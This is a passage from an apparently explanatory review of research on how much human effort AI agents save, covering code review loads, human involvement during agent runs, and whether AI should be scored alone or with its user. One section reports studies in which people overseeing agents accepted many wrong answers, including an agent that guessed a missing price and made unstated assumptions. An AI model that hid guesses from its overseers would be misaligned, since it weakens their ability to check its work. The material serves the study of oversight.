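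Some of the work falls to colleagues outside formal review. Scientific American describes engineers helping co-workers finish incomplete software made with AI, and open-source developers losing time to poor AI-generated submissions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence linking AI-generated contributions to more pressure on reviewers and to defensive measures by open-source projects. A study that followed only accepted pull requests would miss the time volunteers spend rejecting the others.

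### What happens when someone changes the code later?

AI could make code harder to maintain even if it passes review, for instance by adding needless complexity. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested this in a randomized trial. Developers first worked on a program with or without AI assistants, and other developers then extended the resulting code without AI. The trial found no reliable evidence that AI assistance in the first task affected how efficiently the second group worked.

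The first developer's habits and skill seemed to matter more. Code from regular AI users scored better on CodeHealth, an automatic measure of how easy code is to maintain, and some of the improvement remained after someone else changed the code. The first developer's proficiency in Java, the language of the task, made an even larger difference.

This result is evidence against the assumption that AI-assisted code always takes more work later, but it doesn't show that maintenance is equally easy, because the trial could have missed a modest difference. The trial also used assistants from 2025 or earlier and included only one later task. Agents now write large parts of some programs, and companies maintain those programs for years. If the users of agents understand less of their own code, as the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment did, later developers may have nobody who can explain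 it to them.

People build on code that agents write. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found links between agents' pull requests in 4.2% of cases. People more often created these links to extend the earlier code, while agents mostly created them to fix it. The linked pull requests had taken more effort to review, but this may be because developers refer more often to large or important changes.

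Bug reports provide another check on later work. Woodruff says that Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. This makes it less likely that agents create a lot of hidden repair work. But a misspelled label counts as much as a failure that occupies ten people for a weekend, and their paper has no data on outages.

### Could the bottleneck be temporary?

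Firms have only recently begun to adapt. Quartz (2026) notes that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025 and that some code takes months to reach users, so part of the gap that Demirer and colleagues found may be due to this delay. The firms Chen and Stratton studied were already shifting people to review. In the August version of their paper, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14% after adoption.

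Nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, but those tools were active on only 10.8% of pull requests. In a later survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the agents had written, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey.

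Teams can also reorganise the work. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an advertising product for ChatGPT without human-written code. The team used several layers of automated tests and reviewed pull requests in batches. Batching can spare reviewers from repeatedly switching attention, but each change may wait longer for review.

Adding reviewers has limits, because reviewers need to know the code. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, while they would have been expected to do 17.2% if firms had chosen reviewers at random. New employees would need time to learn the code. If agents produce poorer drafts, more reviewers can shorten the queue but not reduce the work each draft requires. Reducing that work would take better agents, which the researchers interviewed by MIT Sloan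 expect.

Chen and Stratton's projections depend heavily on this question. In their model, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%.

Researchers could test whether the bottleneck is easing by measuring reviewers' active minutes per accepted change for two or three years after each firm adopts agents. If early adopters need fewer minutes than recent adopters using the same models in the same month, the likely reason is experience or reorganisation. If the figure drops at all firms when a new model comes out, better AI is the more likely reason. Researchers would also have to count missed errors, because reviews can get faster when people stop reading carefully.

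### How far should a study follow the work?

A practical rule is to follow each change, rather than its author, until the remaining work is too small to reverse the study's result. Researchers should count the time spent by everyone who works on it, including reviewers, colleagues who help, developers who later repair it, and support staff who handle complaints about it. They should do the same for changes made without AI. If timing everyone is too expensive, they can follow a random sample of changes in full.

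Suppose an agent saves 30 minutes per change after counting review time. Each change then needs more later work than one made by hand, with six extra minutes in the first month after merging, three in the second and 1.5 in the third. If the extra work keeps halving each month, only another 1.5 minutes will follow, for a total of 12, so the study can stop with the agent clearly ahead. If the agent had saved only 12 minutes, the extra work would cancel the saving, and the study would have to continue.

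To measure the effort caused by rare failures, a study needs to include more changes as well as follow them for longer. If one agent-written change in 100 causes an outage that takes colleagues 40 hours to resolve, the average is 24 minutes per change, enough to cancel most of a 30-minute saving. A study of 100 changes would have a 37% chance of including no such outage. With 300 changes, the chance falls to about 5%.

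## When does involving a person during the task save effort overall?

Reviewers usually discover an agent's mistakes after the run finishes. Stepping in earlier can prevent some of the later work, but watching the agent, answering its questions and correcting it also take effort. In several studies that compared the same tasks with more and less human involvement, more involvement often improved the result. None of these studies recorded all the time people spent, so the evidence on quality is much stronger than the evidence on total human effort.

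### What does each extra round of effort add?

Shen, Chen and colleagues plot the usefulness of a result against the effort the user has put in so far, which they call collaborative effort scaling (*Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, 2025; published in 2026 as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*). Two agents with the same final score can have very different curves if one needs two rounds of help and the other needs ten. A round ends when the user hands control to the agent or the agent hands it back.

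Three measures summarise the curve, each averaged over many tasks:

- Overall utility is the highest usefulness reached in any round.
- Refinement gain is that highest value minus the usefulness of the first draft.
- Usability drop is the usefulness at the point where a frustrated user would give up, minus the usefulness at the end if the user carries on. The user gives up after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress.

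Suppose the drafts of a travel plan score 0.50, 0.55, 0.52, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.65. The overall utility is 0.70 and the refinement gain is 0.20. A user who gives up after two rounds without progress ends up with a draft that scores 0.52, which is 0.13 below the final draft's 0.65.

Shen and colleagues tested travel planning with a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user and knew preferences that the agent had to find out. The score combined common-sense rules with the user's constraints, and the measure of effort was the number of rounds. These are the results for an agent that first decided whether to involve the user and then acted:

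| Model | Agent alone | Together, first draft | Together, final plan | Together, best draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.637 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.539 |

Working with the user clearly improved the final plan for the two Claude models, but not for the other two. With three of the four models, the final plan was slightly worse than the first draft, so the rounds in between took effort without improving the result. Overall utility doesn't reflect this because it is based on the best draft, which a real user would have to recognise and keep. Scores stopped rising after about five rounds.

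An impatient user does much worse. With Claude Sonnet 4, the usability drop was 0.232, so a user who gave up would be left with a plan scoring about 0.43, compared with 0.617 for the agent alone.

The number of rounds is a crude measure of effort, since one round may require a single word from the user and another may require carefully reading a seven-day itinerary. Shen and colleagues also counted the text each side produced. GPT-4o and Llama often needed much more text from the user without producing correspondingly better plans.

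### Why unfinished tasks matter

The experiment used Collaborative Gym, a test environment in which a person and an agent can both act at any time. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the environment, reported more favourable results for the same task. With GPT-4o, plans made with a simulated user scored 0.667, compared with 0.591 for plans the agent made alone.

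These scores cover only finished plans. Within 30 steps, the agent alone finished 87.3% of plans, while the agent and user together finished 73.5%. If unfinished plans score zero, the averages become 0.873 × 0.591 ≈ 0.52 for the agent alone and 0.735 × 0.667 ≈ 0.49 for the agent and user together, close to the figures Shen and colleagues found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scores higher with a user, at 0.64 compared with 0.57 alone. A study of human effort has to count unfinished tasks because someone spent time on them.

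In 150 sessions, 99 participants worked with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, literature reviews or data analysis, and they finished every task. They preferred the joint result to one the agent had produced alone from the initial request in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews. Participants may have favoured results they had helped to shape. The agent working alone also had no access to wishes that came up later, which is a real disadvantage of not involving a person during the task.

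Shao and colleagues report that the person and agent together averaged about 42 actions and over 500 words per session. Involving a person took more work in literature reviews, where users often had strong views on how to arrange the papers and had to instruct the agent step by step. Involvement also improved the result less often in these reviews, which had the lowest win rate and the least satisfied users.

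How a person is involved also matters. In another test, 20 professional travel planners and data analysts used the same agent with and without a rule that person and agent must take turns. They preferred the version without turns 70% of the time, and one explained that it let them step in whenever they wanted.

### How often do people need to step in?

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a person working alone, an agent working alone and the two working together. Three of the researchers did 27 web tasks, such as finding a particular forum post. The agent showed each proposed action for up to five seconds and carried it out unless the user objected.

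| Who did the task | Success rate | Human steps per task | Interventions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Person with Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.15 | 1.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.93 | – |

With GPT-4o, less than one human intervention per task nearly doubled the success rate. The person and GPT-4o together also succeeded more often than the person alone. That would be complementarity, but the gap of six percentage points is only one or two tasks out of 27. With the much weaker Llama model, people took fewer than half as many steps as they did alone, but succeeded less often.

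The step count excludes the time a user spends watching the agent. The GPT-4o agent took 6.36 steps per task, so a user who waited five seconds at each step would spend another 32 seconds watching. The researchers also knew their own system well, and other people might take longer to notice its mistakes.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system in which users can edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve risky actions. On 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files, the agent alone succeeded 30.3% of the time. Adding a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each task raised the success rate to 51.9%. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, and about once in each of those.

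That figure understates the user's part, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Those answers may account for much of the 21.6-percentage-point gain. The notes came from people who had already worked out how to solve the tasks, and the experiment didn't count their effort. A simulated user without notes, but with a stronger model than the agent's, raised the success rate to 42.6%.

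### More autonomy in programming

Less involvement gave better results in a programming study. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, gave 20 students 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, a more autonomous coding agent. The students used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent. They fixed bugs, added features or analysed data in tasks that agents had failed to solve alone. With Copilot, they had to set up the software and run the code themselves, while OpenHands could do both for them.

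Students solved 60% of tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. For correct solutions, they spent an average of 12.5 minutes with OpenHands and 25.1 minutes with Copilot.

The two times measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted all the time from start to finish for Copilot, but for OpenHands they counted only the gaps between the agent's last action and its first action after the user's next message. OpenHands took 27.9 minutes when the agent's running time is included. The saving in active time is therefore real only if users can do something else for about 15 minutes. In this experiment they had no other task, and one described "just kind of sitting there".

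Failed attempts strengthen the case for the agent. The success rates correspond to 12 of 20 students with OpenHands and five of 20 with Copilot. If every failed attempt took the full 40 minutes, the time per correct solution would be

- with Copilot: (5 × 25.1 + 15 × 40) / 5 ≈ 145 minutes
- with OpenHands, watching throughout: (12 × 27.9 + 8 × 40) / 12 ≈ 55 minutes.

The 40-minute figure is an assumption, because the published averages leave out failures. The calculation shows that raising the success rate can save more human time than speeding up the tasks that succeed.

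Chen and colleagues attribute much of the lower effort to the agent's ability to set up software and debug code. The tasks were also clearly specified, and most students pasted the instructions into the tool, so the result is weak evidence about work in which the user is still deciding what to build. Students also tended to understand Copilot's output better than the agent's, as in Balepur and colleagues' experiment with a more limited chatbot, but the difference in Chen and colleagues' study could be due to chance.

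### Would newer models change these results?

All these experiments used models from 2024 or the first half of 2025. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compares the writings of four early adopters from 2025 with a survey of developers in 2026. Agents now take part in much more of the work, though people remain accountable for it. Ververs and colleagues point to a jump in agents' reliability in November 2025, so the contrast between Copilot and OpenHands may no longer describe the choice developers face.

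People have less to add when agents are better. By July 2025, the leading systems on GAIA's test set scored about 80%, far above the 30.3% that Magentic-UI scored without help from its simulated user. But better models may also make better use of a person's help. In the travel experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model working alone and still gained from the user, whereas GPT-4o did not. Newer models could therefore raise both AI-only and joint performance, and only new experiments can show which has risen more.

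### Can people find the errors afterwards?

Letting an agent work alone saves effort only if someone can easily check its work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in three experiments with 12 participants each.

The first appears to use the same sessions as the user study in *Magentic-UI*. Participants supervised three web tasks at once and could intervene at any time. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting recipes in five of ten, and calculating the savings from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Being able to intervene therefore helped little when people were dividing their attention or didn't know how to correct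 the problem.

In the last experiment, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They saw either the usual record of the agent's actions or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| | Usual record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

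The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. With so few participants, modest differences could be due to chance, but review was unreliable even with almost four minutes of checking per answer.

Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach seemed reasonable. A summary of the approach can hide a mistake in one step, while a full record is too long to read. In the second experiment, people recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. They took longer with the list, about 525 seconds compared with 391. The tasks also differed between displays.

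Stepping in earlier might catch some of these errors. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. A short question at the start would have established where the family lived, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test whether such questions reduce errors or total effort.

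### What if the AI directs the work?

A person can also contribute during a task without managing it. In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the AI divides up the task, tracks progress and asks the person for preferences, judgement, private information or permission. The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the person directs the AI. Sixteen people planned trips and another 16 outlined stories, each using both arrangements for 15 minutes. Both arrangements used GPT-4o.

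When the AI directed the work, accuracy in travel planning rose from 72.7% to 86.7%. Story quality, as scored by a language model, rose from 58.6 to 68.4, and human raters also preferred the stories produced this way. Participants reported about 20% less mental effort on stories. They also reported less effort on travel plans, but that difference could be due to chance.

Because every session lasted 15 minutes, the experiment can't show whether people saved time. It does show that they can achieve more in that time if they spend less of it managing the AI. Tang and colleagues did not test the AI working alone, so the experiment can't show whether either of the two forms of involvement it compared was worth the effort. They reported mainly the statistically significant results, which may make the benefits look more consistent than they were. Some participants felt "carried along" by the AI's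 guidance, and people in that position might overlook its mistakes.

### When the last gains in accuracy cost the most

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi et al., 2026) argues that a firm may save money by leaving part of a task to people. An AI system usually becomes more accurate with more data, a larger model or longer training, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

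In their model, the firm chooses the AI's accuracy *a* to minimise

total cost = *L* · (1 − *δ* · *r*(*a*)) + *κ*(*a*, *Y*),

where *L* is the cost of doing the task with human labour alone, *δ* the share of that labour that AI could technically replace, and *r* the proportion of that share that it does replace. The last term, *κ*, is the cost of building and running an AI of accuracy *a* for *Y* decisions.

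Li and colleagues derive *r* from uncertainty. Suppose a radiologist has to choose between 16 equally likely diagnoses. This takes four yes-or-no decisions, because each can halve the number of possibilities. If the AI narrows the list to two, it has made three of the four decisions, so *r* is 75%. More generally,

*r* = (*H*_task − *H*_AI) / (*H*_task − *H*_required),

where *H*_task is the uncertainty at the start, *H*_AI what remains after the AI's work, and *H*_required what the firm accepts in the finished result. If the AI reaches the required level alone, *r* is 1.

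In this example with invented costs, labour alone costs $100,000 and AI could technically do the whole task (*δ* = 1):

| Share done by AI | Labour | AI | Total for one firm | Total per firm if ten share the AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $51,000 |
| 75% | $25,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 | $27,000 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $14,000 |
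| 100% | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $9,000 |

A single firm does best by leaving a quarter of the work to people, but full automation becomes cheapest when ten firms share the cost of the AI. This matters for current agents because their developers spread the cost of general models over a very large number of users.

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 computer-vision tasks in 263 occupations, using training experiments and a survey of 3,778 experts. For firms that develop their own systems, they estimate that automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share is much larger when firms can use a common service. These figures are model estimates, not observed savings.

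The model assumes that human and AI work are perfect substitutes, so a person can take over exactly where the AI stopped. In practice, the person first has to understand what the AI has done. If that takes a fifth of the original labour, the cost of the 75% option in the example rises from $45,000 to $65,000, which is still the cheapest for a single firm. If it takes more than 45% of the original labour, full automation is cheaper. The assumption also leaves out ways that human and AI work can complement each other, and any errors that people miss in the AI's work.

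The model explains why a firm might leave some work to people, but not when they should do it. A radiologist who chooses between the AI's last two diagnoses can make that choice after the AI has finished, so the result does not support interrupting an agent during a run.

### Which conditions favour involvement?

The experiments support some common arguments for and against involvement better than others.

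| Condition | Favours | What the data show | What is only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is unclear | Early involvement | Collaborative Gym's users usually preferred joint results | That involvement lowers total effort |
| Late errors are costly | Early involvement | None of these studies measured the cost | That early questions prevent enough repair work |
| Results are hard to check | Early involvement | People accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers | That stepping in earlier catches more errors |
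| Checks are cheap | Autonomy | Students did better with an agent that could run its own code | That cheap checks were the reason |
| The agent is reliable | Autonomy | CowPilot's users took fewer steps with the stronger model | How reliable an agent must be before involvement stops paying |
| Interruptions are expensive | Autonomy | Users disliked needless approvals and constant watching | How many minutes an interruption takes |

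The evidence on interruptions comes mainly from interviews with Magentic-UI's users. Many wanted to run tasks in the background, and one felt that constant watching defeated the purpose. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted to approve payments. Several wanted more clarifying questions when a request was vague, and two preferred to answer them all at once.

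Different parts of a task can need different amounts of involvement. In the billing example, the agent can look for the faulty line alone, because tests show whether it has fixed the error. But the company must decide whether refunds follow the same rule, and tests can check this only if someone has already written the decision down. The best time to ask is before the run starts, while the programmer is still thinking about invoices and the agent hasn't changed anything. If the question only comes up later, the break-even calculation has to include both the interruption and the repair it might prevent.

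## Should an AI system be scored alone or together with its user?

In the billing example, an agent could stop to ask whether refunds follow the same rounding rule. Asking doesn't help it on a benchmark where nobody answers, while an agent that guesses will sometimes be right. With a programmer present, the same question can prevent a long repair. The agents' ranking may therefore depend on whether the score measures the AI alone or the AI and its user together.

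### Three ways to score people and AI together

A joint score has to weigh the quality of the result against the human effort behind it. The invented figures below are for three assistants. A works mostly alone, B asks questions, and C needs steering throughout. Each entry is the quality, from 0 to 100, for a given total of human minutes, including reviewers' time.

| Assistant | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
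|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| B | 50 | 66 | 84 | 88 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 70 | 95 |

One form of score subtracts effort from quality:

score = quality − *w* × minutes,

where *w* is the number of quality points that a minute of human time is worth. Each assistant gets the score at its best number of minutes. Another form fixes a budget of minutes and compares quality at that budget. A third uses the whole curve of quality against minutes, which its average height can reduce to one number.

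| Score | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, *w* = 0.25 | 69.5 | 79.0 | 85.0 | C |
| Subtraction, *w* = 0.75 | 66.3 | 69.0 | 65.0 | B |
| Subtraction, *w* = 1.25 | 63.8 | 59.0 | 45.0 | A |
| Budget of 10 minutes | 72 | 66 | 40 | A |
| Budget of 20 minutes | 74 | 84 | 70 | B |
| Budget of 40 minutes | 75 | 88 | 95 | C |
| Average height, 5 to 20 minutes | 72.3 | 69.3 | 46.7 | A |
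| Average height, 5 to 40 minutes | 73.6 | 78.9 | 67.1 | B |

Each assistant ranks first in at least two rows, although every row uses the same data. The full curve is more useful than its average because people can use it to choose an assistant for the time they have. If straight lines join the points, A is best up to about 14 minutes, B from there to about 33, and C beyond that. A fixed budget suits a doctor with ten minutes per patient. Subtraction suits people who can use spare minutes for other work, if someone can put a value on those minutes.

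Marilyn Walker, who had studied shifts of initiative in conversation with Whittaker, used subtraction in the mid-1990s. In *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, Walker defined

performance = quality of solution − collaborative effort.

Collaborative effort is a weighted sum of both participants' messages, inferences and memory retrievals. Walker simulated pairs of agents that had to agree on furniture for a two-room house, with each piece worth between 10 and 56 points. Some agents gave a reason with every proposal, for example that the green rug was worth 56 points, although their partner already knew this. Walker ran 200 conversations for each strategy and each of three ranges of memory.

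Changing only the weights on messages, inferences and retrievals changed whether giving reasons helped or hurt performance. When all three weights were zero, giving reasons made no significant difference. When retrieval accounted for most of the effort, giving reasons improved performance for agents with medium or large memories, since a reminder can make a search unnecessary. When each message had a weight of ten points and the other weights were zero, giving reasons lowered performance for agents with small or large memories.

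A July 2026 note by METR offers a more general version, the expenditure-adjusted score. It is the score *ŝ* that, if it came free, would be worth as much as the system's result at the best level of expenditure:

*U*(*ŝ*, 0) = max over *x* of *U*(*s*(*x*), *x*),

where *s*(*x*) is the score at expenditure *x* and *U* is the value of a result after allowing for what it took. If *U* is quality minus *w* times minutes, this is the subtraction in the table. With *w* = 0.75, a free result of 69 is worth as much as B's result of 84 after 20 minutes.

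*U* doesn't have to be linear. According to the note, going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. A team that can use only results above 90 has to choose C, regardless of the average scores.

According to the note, people and agents may also work differently when they expect a day than when they expect a week. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat the first ten minutes of a 40-minute session as a ten-minute result, because someone who knew they had only ten minutes might have skipped the planning and started drafting. Researchers may need separate sessions for each budget to draw the whole curve accurately, which makes this form the most expensive.

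### Centaur evaluations

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose that researchers use "centaur evaluations" more often. In these evaluations, a person and an AI solve a task jointly. Each evaluation specifies who takes part, what training they have, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the outcome.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows a formula from economics to describe the result:

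*Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*).

In the equation *Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*), *Y* is the performance of the person and model *i* together, *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human time. Economists use the same letters for output, capital and labour. The person's performance alone is *f*ᵢ(0, *L*), and the AI's is *f*ᵢ(*K*, 0). The proposal also calls for reporting the marginal value of human time, ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*L*, which is how much one more minute improves the result.

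In the invented data, B gains 18 points between 10 and 20 minutes, or 1.8 per minute, and only 0.2 per minute after that. If a minute is worth 0.75 points, the person should continue to 20 minutes but not to 40. Marginal value is a poor way to rank assistants, because C gains the most between 10 and 20 minutes, at 3 points per minute, but starts from only 40 points.

The formula does not specify whose minutes count toward *L*. For a fair comparison, *L* should be total human effort, including any checking that the participant leaves to colleagues.

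Haupt and Brynjolfsson's main argument is that scoring models alone leads developers to build models that do human tasks rather than models that work well with people. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, and most benchmarks give a model a task and score what it produces without a person. On the project page, Haupt writes, "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily."

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case and adds that AI-only tests give developers little reason to make models better at asking good questions or building a shared understanding with their users. It cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI was not always the best teammate, because people found it harder to predict when a complex model would be wrong.

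The first step of the argument is plausible, since companies advertise their benchmark scores. The second is harder to establish, because employers' wish to reduce wage costs would encourage automation under any scoring system, and neither paper measures how much of the trend is due to benchmarks.

A joint score doesn't necessarily favour systems that work with people, either. Subtracting points for human time rewards developers for reducing it, and they reduce it most by leaving the person out. In the example, the assistant that works mostly alone wins when a minute is worth 1.25 points. Joint scores can show whether a person's time improves the result, but anyone who wants to preserve human work for its own sake has to give it a value in the score.

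Some benchmark designers have taken up the idea. *UpBench* (2025), which is based on real jobs from the labour market, builds human feedback into the test. *CentaurEval* (2025) uses programming tasks meant to require both a person and an AI. The tasks contain enough repetition and low-level detail to make purely manual work inefficient, and they are supposed to be too hard for an AI working alone. Such tasks are good for comparing how well different assistants collaborate. But because the designers deliberately chose tasks that need collaboration, the results can't show how often ordinary work benefits from it. Better models may also eventually solve these tasks without help.

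### The case for scoring the AI alone

Researchers can run an AI-only test overnight on every new model, as often as they like. A joint test needs new participants each time, because people who have already solved a task are no longer suitable for it. If a test uses 100 sessions and 20 models come out in a year, the joint version needs 2,000 human sessions. An AI-only test that compares models with people needs the 100 human sessions only once.

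Joint scores also depend on who takes part. A company could improve its score by recruiting better users, without changing the model. Assigning users to models at random solves this problem within one study, but not when readers compare a study of experienced engineers with another company's study of students. Kulveit and colleagues consider skill at working with AI a particularly important source of distortion and want researchers to measure it first.

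The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) illustrates the strengths of scoring an AI system alone. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. More skilful users can't explain this rise, because no user helped the agents.

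A client can't read the saving in effort directly from the index, because it also depends on how long results take to check. When the client tries the AI first and redoes failures by hand, a 41.3% success rate saves time only if checking a result takes less than 41.3% of the time the project takes by hand. The AI is clearly worth trying for a video that takes 20 hours to make and one to watch, but not for a financial model that takes almost as long to check as to build. As long as nobody helps the agent during the run, the client can estimate the saving from an AI-only score and measured review times, without a full joint test.

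For some purposes, the AI's unaided ability is what matters. Someone who wants to know whether an agent could run a research project unattended learns little from a score achieved with a capable scientist's help. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and give the example of self-driving cars, which need thorough testing on their own. They also point out that tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, are tests of a person and an AI together. Testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate what a malicious user could do with it.

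### Why AI-only tests still need people

Tests that score an AI alone still depend partly on people. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability, so it depends on the people METR timed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more reliable than any one model's horizon.

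Human time isn't an even scale of difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon describes how hard a task the AI can do, not how much work it saves its user.

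The human sessions become more expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, considers timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, which would take 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialists' work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Researchers can reuse the results for later models, but only until the tasks become too easy for them.

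Open-ended work also requires people to judge the AI's results. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, includes longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. METR nevertheless rated some newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

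A program can't determine whether a test design is useful, so METR needs experts to grade each new model's attempts. Expert grading removes part of the cost advantage of AI-only scoring and makes the scores depend on the graders' standards. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

### Do people and AI do better together than the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of many experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a stricter comparison than asking whether AI helps people. If a person alone scores 70, the AI alone 80 and the two together 77, the AI has raised the person's score by seven points, but the pair still scores three points lower than the AI alone. An employer who could use the AI alone but paired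 it with a person would pay for human time and get a worse result.

Chance can make collaboration look worse than it is when a pair is compared with whichever partner scored higher alone. Suppose the person and the AI are equally good alone, and the measured average for each has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two averages will be about 1.7 points (3/√π) above their true level on average, because it was selected for being higher. A pair that is as good as either partner alone would then seem to fall short by 1.7 points. Larger samples reduce this bias. Researchers can avoid it by using one set of results to decide which partner is better and a separate set to measure how much better.

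The average also combines very different kinds of work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes collaboration as failing in judgement tasks and succeeding in creation tasks. For example, a person choosing between two diagnoses may overrule an AI that is right, while a person drafting a text with an AI can keep the best parts of what each has written.

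The review's example of a successful collaboration comes from psychology. An AI model named Centaur had learned to predict people's choices from a large collection of experiments. Researchers improved their own theory by studying the choices that Centaur predicted well and the theory predicted badly. The new theory predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and people could still understand it. The collaboration may have worked because the researchers didn't have to decide case by case whether to trust the AI. But one project can't establish how often such collaborations succeed, and the review doesn't compare the researchers' effort with that of a team without the AI.

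The experiments in the meta-analysis predate current agents. Later experiments that vary human involvement found gains for some models and none for others, so the 2024 average is a weak guide to any particular system. A slightly worse joint result may also be the better choice if it takes much less human time.

### Measuring a pair with a simulated analyst

Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, designed measures for one kind of joint work. An analyst and an agent try to find out which of hundreds of sensors on a semiconductor production line are linked to faulty products. The agent proposes a chart of selected sensors, and the analyst accepts, rejects or changes it. The agent keeps these judgements for later sessions. Li and Nakahara propose five measures:

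- Complementarity is whether the pair does better than both the analyst alone and the agent alone.
- Intervention efficiency is how many interventions the pair needs to reach a set standard, and how much each one improves the result.
- Appropriate reliance is how often the analyst accepts good proposals and rejects bad ones. A related figure records how widely the pair searched.
- Knowledge retention is whether the agent needs fewer interventions in later sessions.
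- Agency is whether the analyst feels in control, measured with questionnaires that also cover trust and workload.

Logs are enough to calculate the first four. To test them, Li and Nakahara used a simulated analyst with three adjustable traits: how many of the important sensors it knew, how readily it accepted proposals, and how much it explored. They ran 4,980 sessions on real data from 1,567 production runs.

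The pair beat both solo arms in 34.7% of the combinations of settings. It won in 93% of combinations when the analyst knew none of the important sensors, in 80% when the analyst knew a quarter of them, and in none when the analyst knew half or more. The 34.7% figure is an average that weights the five levels of expertise equally. If four fifths of real analysts knew at least half the important sensors and the rest were split evenly between the two lowest levels, the average would be about 17%.

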